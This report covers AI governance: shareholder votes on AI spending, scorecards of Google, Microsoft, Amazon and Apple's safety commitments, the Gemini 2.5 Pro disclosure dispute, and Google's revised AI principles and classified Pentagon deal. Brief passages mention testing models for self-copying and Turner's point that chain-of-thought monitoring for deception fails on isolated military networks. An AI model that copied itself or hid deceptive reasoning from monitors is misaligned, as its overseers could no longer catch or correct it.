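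SOC Investment Group has proposals about returns on AI spending for the 2027 shareholder meetings. At Amazon, it wants a report covering data centres, the company's own AI models and its investments in AI developers, as well as how much future revenue Amazon would need to match its performance over the past ten years. Such a report would address the agency problem by helping investors decide whether the spending is wasteful. It would help with safety only if Amazon also disclosed how much of the money goes to testing and safeguards, which the group did not request.

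### Will the votes continue?

The SEC may abolish rule 14a-8 before those meetings. Its staff used to tell companies informally, on request, whether they would object to leaving out a proposal. In November 2025 they stopped answering most of these requests for a season, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). They still answered when a company argued that state law did not allow shareholders to vote on the subject. In August 2026 they stopped answering those requests too, according to *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026). Companies now have to judge for themselves what the rule lets them leave out, and shareholders who disagree can go to court.

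After the SEC stopped answering companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals, companies included a larger share of them. By mid-June 2026 they had included 66% of known proposals, up from 59% a year earlier, according to Reuters figures in IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee as regulator ends involvement* (2026). Shareholders filed only six federal lawsuits over exclusions. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that the decision "did not create the chaos that many feared" and concluded that the agency's involvement had been unnecessary, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. One season is weak evidence for that conclusion. Companies still had to follow the rule, and some may have been careful because they knew that regulators and investors were watching.

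On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine whether a shareholder proposal reaches the ballot. Comments closed on November 20, and the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 season of annual meetings, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a set of arguments for investors lobbying Congress against the change. Experts think a court challenge could pause the rescission, according to *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026).

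A second change would make it harder for shareholders to seek votes without the company's help. Without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting and pay to collect votes for it. But management could cast the votes of anyone who returned the company's voting card without ticking a box to prevent this. McRitchie complains that silence would count as consent. Many shareholders will leave the box empty without thinking about a proposal that the card does not list.

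Companies and states would then set the terms. Atkins hopes that states will compete to design sensible rules, while investors quoted by Webb and Gambetta fear a race to the bottom, since managers have a large say in where a company incorporates. In Texas, for example, a 2025 law lets certain listed companies require a proposer to own $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, and to solicit holders of two-thirds of the voting power. Some companies may keep the old arrangement voluntarily. Microsoft agreed in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center to preserve shareholders' proposal rights, but only through 2027, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*.

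### The case against shareholder proposals

The SEC's main objection to Rule 14a-8 is legal. In his *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* (2026), Atkins argues that Congress never gave the agency power to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on, and that this decision belongs to the states. The SEC adds policy reasons in its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), arguing that the rule has strayed from its original purpose, that many of its supposed benefits never appeared, and that a federal rule has kept states and companies from developing better rules.

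Shareholder proposals also face practical objections. Somebody with $2,000 of stock can put a pet cause to a vote at a company worth trillions. Two conservative proposals at Alphabet, on viewpoint diversity and content moderation, each won about 0.2% of the vote, and less than 1% when the Class B shares are excluded. Managers have to answer every proposal, and a company that agrees to write a report may produce a long one that changes nothing. Most shareholders also know little about testing AI models for severe risks, so their votes may reflect news coverage more than the actual danger.

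For the largest companies, expense is not a strong argument for abolishing the rule. McRitchie reports the SEC's estimate that abolition would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal. At that rate, Alphabet's ten proposals cost it about half a million dollars in a year when it was on course to spend $200 billion, mostly on AI. The SEC put no dollar value on the benefits.

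McRitchie cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who found that share prices rose by an abnormal 1.3% when a corporate governance proposal passed. This supports the claim that proposals can make boards serve shareholders better, but it is weak evidence that they can improve AI safety, because an effective safety proposal might lower profits and the share price while benefiting everybody else. Shareholder proposals also do not pass at Alphabet.

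Proposals let shareholders vote on harm to others without giving up their investment, an advantage these studies do not capture. In the takeover example of Hart and Zingales, shareholders who would all vote against a harmful policy still sell to a bidder who adopts it, because each decides alone. A vote is therefore one of the few ways for shareholders who care about such harm to influence a company they continue to own, provided the board listens.

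Abolishing shareholder proposals would leave director elections as shareholders' main vote on how a company handles AI. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Suspicion of Shareholder Proposals Hurts Corporate Democracy* calls elections a blunt instrument, since a vote against a director does not explain what the director did wrong. Elections give outside shareholders even less influence at Alphabet, where Hennessy, who chairs both the board and the committee that evaluates shareholder proposals, would have kept his seat even if they had voted overwhelmingly against him. He won re-election in June with 85% of the vote, but his support would have been about 54% without the Class B shares.

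## Do the companies keep their voluntary safety commitments?

AI companies made their best-known safety promises to governments in 2023 and 2024. The promises were not legally binding, and the shareholders and directors of the largest companies have shown little interest in enforcing them. Outsiders have tried to check whether the companies kept their promises, mostly by reading what the companies publish.

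### The White House and Seoul promises

Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among seven companies that made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, such as help with weapons or an ability to copy themselves. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. They agreed to reward people who report flaws, to mark AI-generated sound and images, and to publish what their models can do and how they tested them. Finally, they agreed to study risks to society and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

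Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found much of the commitments' wording vague. Companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams and to protect children, but the text did not define what would count as doing so. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and nobody was assigned to check compliance in the meantime.

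On May 21, 2024, sixteen companies made another eight commitments at a summit in South Korea, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, along with companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Apple did not sign. Each company agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, publish a safety framework, and explain how outsiders such as governments took part in the testing. According to Tech Monitor, the companies also agreed to end work on any product whose risks they could not reduce. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt but thought regulation would have to back it up. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks by the deadline, which was another summit in February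 2025.

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. For each of the 16 companies, they searched the documents it had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. A company got a point for each question only if its documents contained enough evidence. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

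Wang and colleagues gave an average score of 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Google got 23 points, Microsoft 22, Amazon 20 and Apple 4. The table shows the share of points awarded for each commitment.

| Commitment | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Apple | All 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking models to find dangers | 67% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 53% |
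| Protecting model weights | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 23% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 86% | 71% | 86% | 14% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 55% |
| Helping with society's problems | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 35% |
| All 30 questions | 77% | 73% | 67% | 13% | 53% |

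The study's headline average for protecting model weights is 17%, with Palantir scored as zero. The average rises to 23% if Palantir, a software company, keeps the full marks it got automatically because the researchers did not think it developed frontier models.

One of the 30 questions is whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with harmful uses of its products. To get the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google passed because its trust and safety staff carry out ethics reviews and impact assessments before a launch. Microsoft had a responsible AI council, Amazon trained its employees in fairness and privacy, and Apple had a Responsible AI team, but none of the three published evidence that a trust and safety team had any power. The only other company to pass was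 Inflection, a chatbot start-up. The point added 3.3 percentage points to Google's score, which accounts for its entire lead over Microsoft.

Such a small lead means little, because the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 combinations. They agreed on 76%, but two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. The order also changes if each commitment counts equally, instead of each question, with Microsoft overtaking Google by 74% to 72%.

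The gap between Apple and the other three is much too large to explain this way. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off date, which may account for some of the gap. It earned its four points by joining a government-run consortium that all 16 companies belonged to, describing what its models could do, and publishing research on safety and on privacy.

### What the scores can and can't show

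The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company that protected its model weights perfectly and never described how would score zero. Suppose a share c of companies keeps a promise, and a share d of those companies publishes proof of it. The average score is then about

score = c × d.

A score of 17% could mean that every company protects its weights but only 17% explain how, or that only 17% protect them and all of those explain how. Companies have a good reason for secrecy, since a detailed description of their defenses could help a thief. But at least one company passed each of the three questions about weights, so Wang and colleagues think the others could disclose more with little risk.

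A point does not prove that a company kept its promise, either. The researchers took company documents at face value and gave credit for a useful step even if the company's other conduct undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies whose main models produce no sound or images automatically passed all four questions about marking such content.

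The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the promises. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Google, Microsoft and Amazon, averaged 74%, and the other companies 41%. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. Google, for example, would surely have published Gemini's benchmark results anyway. To measure the effect of a promise, researchers would need to know what the companies did before July 2023 and compare them with similar companies that never signed. There are few of those, because nearly every leading American developer signed.

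Companies could make future promises easier to check. Wang and colleagues want each company to publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what it has done. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its actions on each of its promises.

### Newer scorecards

Newer scorecards cover Google in more detail than the other three companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using survey answers and evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best and chose their own weights for the indicators.

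Google DeepMind got a C, or 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28. Google DeepMind's grades ranged from a B- for sharing information to a D for existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It got a C- for governance and accountability. The institute still could not tell which body inside Google can halt a deployment without top executives' agreement.

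The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and this affects what it measures. A company can improve its record by endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, or by answering the institute's survey. But these are only two of the 37 indicators, and the outside experts assign the grades. The index also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, which is a bigger problem for judging the largest technology companies. Inclusion depends mainly on how capable a company's own models are, so the index misses the influence a company has when it rents out other developers' models or chooses the AI features on a phone.

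*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures openness rather than safety. It scores 13 developers on what they disclose about how they built a model, what the model is like and how people use it. The average score was 40 out of 100, down significantly from the year before, according to Stanford University (2025). Google and Amazon ranked in the middle, and the index did not include Microsoft or Apple. Neither Google nor Amazon scored any points for information about the model itself, even basics such as the kinds of input it accepts, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Neither disclosed any of the key information about energy, emissions and water, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

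The transparency index suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to be very open. If so, a scorecard can push the worst companies up to the average without making the average company more open.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks compliance with the Seoul commitments by grading the companies' published policies and any evidence that they follow them. In February 2025 it found that most of the sixteen signatories had not fully met their commitments, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group named Meta, Mistral and xAI among them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had at least published frameworks, and Apple had made no commitment at Seoul.

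### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, a developer's description of a model and its safety tests. Google called the release "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said the company had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model was ready for its full launch, according to TIME. But by then Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap".

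Google published a short model card on April 16, 22 days after the release. On April 28 it added a 17-page document on specific tests, which had found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them. A longer technical report appeared in late June.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians from both houses, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, they called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name the outside testers and give the dates of their tests.

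Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. It also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model. But it admitted that the UK institute received the model only after its release, so the institute's tests could not have influenced the decision to launch.

Google's defense is strongest on its promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google says it did this, and PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses it only of violating the spirit of that commitment by publishing late. Google's defense is weaker on its promise to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in testing. Journalists asked Google in early April whether the UK institute had tested the model and waited nearly five months for an answer.

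Other developers had similar lapses. Nolan reports that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a safety report for it when the parliamentarians wrote their letter. A promise that covers only the most powerful models allows OpenAI's excuse, and a promise without a deadline makes long delays hard to condemn.

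Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, publishing a safety report at launch and giving the UK institute early access. A reviewer complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google published only a brief summary of its later tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In 2026 Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a few cybersecurity partners about two weeks before Dragan and Popa published their account of its safety. Under the parliamentarians' definition, the account was not late, because the public did not yet have the model. Releasing models in stages gives a company time to finish its safety documents without keeping early customers waiting. The criticism in 2025 may have encouraged Google to improve, but so may new laws requiring developers to publish safety information.

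### Which promises do companies keep?

If companies keep promises mainly when doing so is easy or good for business, they should do best at reporting what they would want to publish anyway. The White House commitment on public reporting is the best test of this. The companies had promised to publish this information, so not publishing it broke the promise. The table shows how many companies passed each of Wang and colleagues' seven questions on reporting.

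| What companies promised to report | Companies that passed, out of 16 | Passed among the four |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | 16 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Limitations | 12 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Appropriate uses | 12 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Risks to society | 7 | Google, Amazon |
| Safety evaluations | 5 | Google, Amazon |
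| Results of attacks on the model | 5 | Microsoft |

Every company described what its model could do, which also serves as advertising. Fifteen listed inappropriate uses, which may help a company avoid blame when a customer misuses its model. Only five shared safety evaluations, and only five published the results of test attacks on their models. These tests cost money, and bad results can deter customers.

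The low numbers at the bottom of the table have other possible causes. Publishing attacks may teach criminals how to get around a model's safeguards, which gives companies a reason to withhold them. The researchers were also strict about what counted as a safety evaluation. Microsoft published safety results for its Phi-4 model but got no point because the results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

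The companies also favored easier steps on the other commitments. Seven added AI to an existing program that pays people for reporting flaws, but only four set up new rewards. Eight got credit for having outsiders attack their models, including Cohere and Nvidia, which earned it by taking part in a public challenge. Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for all the dangers listed in the commitment. They were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the US government, although Microsoft has since agreed to government testing.

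Cost and profit don't fully explain the scores. Teaching the public about AI would cost these companies almost nothing, yet none of the 16 earned the point for it. Protecting model weights is clearly good for business, because a thief could otherwise copy a model that was very expensive to train. It still has the lowest score of any commitment in the study's headline results, though secrecy is a more likely reason for this than neglect.

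Marking AI-generated content earns companies little money, but the eight companies that made sound or images averaged 84% on this commitment. Six of those eight help run the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which sets a common technical standard for such marks. A promise is easier to keep when competitors adopt the same measure, because no company loses customers by going first.

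The promise to stop developing or releasing a model is the most expensive to keep. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous level. Some companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Google's current framework allows it to keep training a model that it considers too dangerous to release, which is hard to reconcile with its Seoul promise to stop work on products whose risks it cannot reduce.

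A company can defend making a pause conditional, because in Gan's model a company that slows down by itself achieves only part of the safety benefit. The head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause, but the Future of Life Institute points out that such offers depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify. Microsoft still promises in its framework to pause on its own if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

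## What happened to Google's limits on its own AI?

Google has set limits on its own AI since 2018, long enough to show what happens to such limits when they become expensive. They grew out of a staff protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google started work on the program in 2017. After news of its contract spread in early 2018, roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

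Google seemed to give up little money by leaving Maven. The contract was worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, though leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff hoped for up to $250 million a year. After the protest led Google to leave, the data company Palantir took over the work, and its involvement in Maven has since grown to $13 billion.

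A week after the announcement, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles, which listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. One was technology likely to cause overall harm, though Google allowed exceptions where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The other three, which had no such exception, were weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

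That summer DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis signed too, as did Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google.

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications, so it may have given up a contract it was unlikely to win. The Pentagon canceled the contract in 2021, and in December 2022 Google won a share of the $9 billion replacement while the 2018 principles were still in force.

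### Products Google declined to sell

In December 2018 Google announced that its cloud business would not offer a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. Customers could use Google's software to find a face in a picture, but not to learn whose face it was. Amazon was already selling a service that could do this, so Google was probably losing some sales. Google made a narrow exception in 2019 for media companies identifying celebrities in their footage, and Google Photos groups a user's own pictures by face. But Google kept the main limit for years, although no law required it.

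Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud unit had turned down a financial company that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might discriminate by race or gender. It had also blocked new features for reading people's emotions. These products were tiny next to Google's advertising business and could easily have led to embarrassing headlines, so caution may have made commercial sense too.

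### The outside council and Timnit Gebru

On March 26, 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to discuss hard cases under the principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, mainly because of her views on transgender rights. Google dissolved the council on April 4. The council was only advisory, so Google lost little formal oversight, but employee pressure had helped end an experiment in outside review. Google's later AGI Futures Council consists of the company's own managers and directors.

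The next dispute concerned whether Google's researchers could criticize its technology. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with several colleagues about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They discussed the energy the models use, the biases they absorb from internet text, and their ability to produce fluent but misleading writing. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that without an answer she would arrange a date to leave. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

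Dean said that the paper went to internal review only a day before its deadline and ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and Pichai apologized for the distrust the affair had caused. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The Next Web later wrote that Google had fired the leaders of its ethics team, though Google disputes that it fired Gebru. Either way, the team lost both leaders within three months, and its remaining members had reason to be careful about what they wrote.

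### Launch reviews after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT. It presented LaMDA, a model built for open-ended conversation, in May 2021, but let the public try only limited demonstrations. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had refused to release an earlier chatbot because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, and that the chatbot's two main developers left to found a start-up. Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google's leaders told a staff meeting that the company had to be more careful than a start-up because a chatbot's mistakes could damage Google's reputation.

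Google soon loosened its rules. In January 2023, The New York Times described an internal presentation in which the company planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and create a "green lane" to speed up fairness and ethics reviews. That April, Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance group, had told colleagues that some compromises might be necessary. Products still needed a perfect score on child safety, but a fairness score of 80% or 85%, instead of 99%, might be enough for a launch.

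The same Bloomberg report, which drew on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, described tests of Google's new chatbot, Bard. One employee called Bard a pathological liar. Another found that its advice on scuba diving could lead to serious injury or death. Members of Gennai's team concluded that Bard was not ready, but she overruled them, according to the report. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who chose a limited launch with extra safeguards and warnings. Google opened Bard to the public on March 21, 2023, and called it an "experiment", much as it later did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

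The main difference was that Google now had a serious competitor. Better technology explains little of Google's change, because Bard first ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. The competitor's role fits the argument that a company with profits to spare can be careful, and becomes less careful when a rival threatens those profits.

But Google's earlier caution was also good for business. A chatbot's false answers could damage trust in Google's search engine, and its good answers could replace the pages where Google sold advertisements. Before ChatGPT, a manager who cared only about profit might have held LaMDA back as well. Google apparently kept its child safety standard even as it rushed to compete, which suggests that competition weakens limits less when they are backed by criminal law and public outrage.

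### The 2025 revision

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the 2018 principles. Hassabis, by then chief executive of Google DeepMind, announced the new version in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

| Subject | 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| General harm | No technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Google develops AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
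| Weapons | None whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | No specific rule |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific rule |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Human oversight and due diligence to keep AI in line with them |

Google's old AI principles already let it weigh benefits against risks, but they prohibited weapons and unlawful surveillance regardless of the benefits. The new principles let Google weigh the benefits and risks of those uses too.

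Hassabis and Manyika justified the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", The Next Web reports. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. Human rights groups and some employees objected that Google had weakened clear red lines, according to Nolan. Human Rights Watch argued that the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

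Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until 2026, raises a more basic objection in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He argues that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. A promise to weigh the benefits when the time comes doesn't prevent that. Google could have narrowed its ban instead of removing it. There is a case for some flexibility, since a total ban on military uses would rule out missile defense, which Turner himself would allow.

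### The classified Pentagon agreement

By 2025 Google was already doing a good deal of military work. That July the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI to prototype AI tools for uses from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the documents, which became public only after a lawsuit. In December the Pentagon launched an AI platform that used Gemini, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for the Pentagon's three million staff to use on unclassified systems.

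In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their products, according to Turner. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk and told defense contractors to stop using its models.

On April 27, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai in a letter to refuse classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents. According to The Decoder, they argued that refusing such work was the only way to guarantee that Google played no part in any harm, because its own staff could not know how the military used its AI on classified systems. Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified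 Military Work* (2026).

The agreement lets the Pentagon connect its own software to Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the terms The Next Web quotes, Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. Legal experts think this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The word "lawful" also adds little protection, because officials can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system combine it into detailed profiles of Americans.

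According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but that Google's had no such guarantee. These comparisons are provisional because Google has not published its contract. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Google and six other companies for copies of their contracts. She also asked whether their safety staff could stop a use that crossed a red line.

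The agreement may also weaken Google's technical safeguards. Turner expects any credible safety case for Gemini to rely on monitoring its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) for signs of deception. Google's staff can't do that on a network with no connection to Google, and Turner doubts the military has people trained to do it. He is guessing about the technical arrangements, but the same problem applies to any safeguard that depends on the developer seeing what its model does.

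Google did turn down one military project that year, withdrawing in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but The Next Web reports that, according to records Bloomberg reviewed, an internal ethics review came first. Even Turner takes this as evidence that the review can stop some projects. Google seems to distinguish between building a weapon and supplying a general-purpose model that somebody else may use in one. Reviewers can examine and reject a drone controller, but they have much less to examine when a customer may use Gemini for any legal purpose without having to tell them what it is.

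### One employee's campaign

Turner spent the months before the agreement trying to prevent it. He thought Google would hardly notice if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but could not easily replace a few stars. He therefore concentrated on Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean. In March, Dean and other Google employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon.

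Turner quotes a New York Times report that the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, which had already pulled out of Maven under pressure from its staff. The 2018 protest was still making Google a less attractive supplier eight years later.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to review contracts, with two seats for the cloud business. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Executives could overrule its advice, but the company's AI staff would learn of this in a yearly report. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner says people who worked for them liked it but warned him that an answer would take months. He says he had received no evaluation by the time Google signed.

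This is an angry account by one participant. Turner was not present when executives discussed the deal. Because the contract contained no binding limits, he infers that Dean never threatened to resign. He also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so adopting them would have meant losing the agreement. His account is good evidence that Google had no quick way to consider an ethical objection from its staff, but weaker evidence of why its leaders signed.

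### Have the principles changed?

Google's leaders defended the agreement. Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days", according to Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. He argued that democracies would benefit from responsible technology if the company stayed engaged with governments (*Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, 2026). A spokesperson told Gizmodo that Google's government work included logistics, translation, cybersecurity and fleet maintenance. The spokesperson also repeated that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

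Turner reports that Hassabis told employees "nothing's changed about our principles", and points out that Hassabis had co-written the post announcing the removal of the bans. His claim is plainly wrong about the text of the principles, but it makes more sense as a description of Google's practice, since the company still weighs benefits against harms and still refuses to build some weapons. The 2018 principles might not have prohibited the Pentagon agreement, because Gemini's main purpose is not to injure anyone.

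But the old wording would have made the agreement harder to defend. Employees could have pointed to specific bans on weapons and surveillance, and Google would have had to explain why those bans did not apply. Under the new wording, Google only has to believe that the benefits outweigh the risks, and it can hardly judge that when it can't see what its customer is doing.

Hassabis, who had once tried and failed to win DeepMind more independence from Google, also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch". He preferred to rely on trust and on having people like himself involved in decisions. According to The Next Web, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, said that management had similarly responded to staff concerns mainly by encouraging them to trust the company's leaders to sign good contracts. Turner responds that the people involved in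 decisions face the same pressures as a board would, with less transparency and more money at stake.

### Employees' leverage in 2018 and 2026

The 2026 protest drew a much smaller share of employees than the Maven petition. About 4,000 of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees signed the Maven petition, or nearly 5%. By early May, the 2026 letter had around a thousand signatures at a company of about 190,000, or roughly 0.5%. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many employees had not heard of the agreement because Google never clearly announced it to them.

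Organizing had also become harder and riskier. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry. In 2024 Google fired 28 employees after protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. A third of the 2026 letter's signers asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to The Next Web.

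Refusing also looked riskier than in 2018. The Pentagon had just shown with Anthropic what it might do to a company that refused. Google sold cloud services to many other government agencies and was fighting the Justice Department in two antitrust cases. Much of the pressure therefore came from a customer that, as the government, could punish Google in ways no ordinary customer could. The money mattered less, since even a $200 million contract is only a tenth of 1% of what Alphabet expected to spend on capital projects in 2026.

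More companies were also involved this time. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. If Google had refused, the military would still have had plenty of other AI models to use. That weakens the case for refusing in order to prevent harm, though not the case for refusing in order to avoid taking part.

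Anthropic refused and was still able to go public in November. Google, one of its largest shareholders, would not insist on the same limits.

Few people resigned over the agreement at first. Turner left, and so did René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who complained that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, 2026). When Turner published his essay in July, he knew of no other resignations. Liguori resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). The BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave (cited in EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

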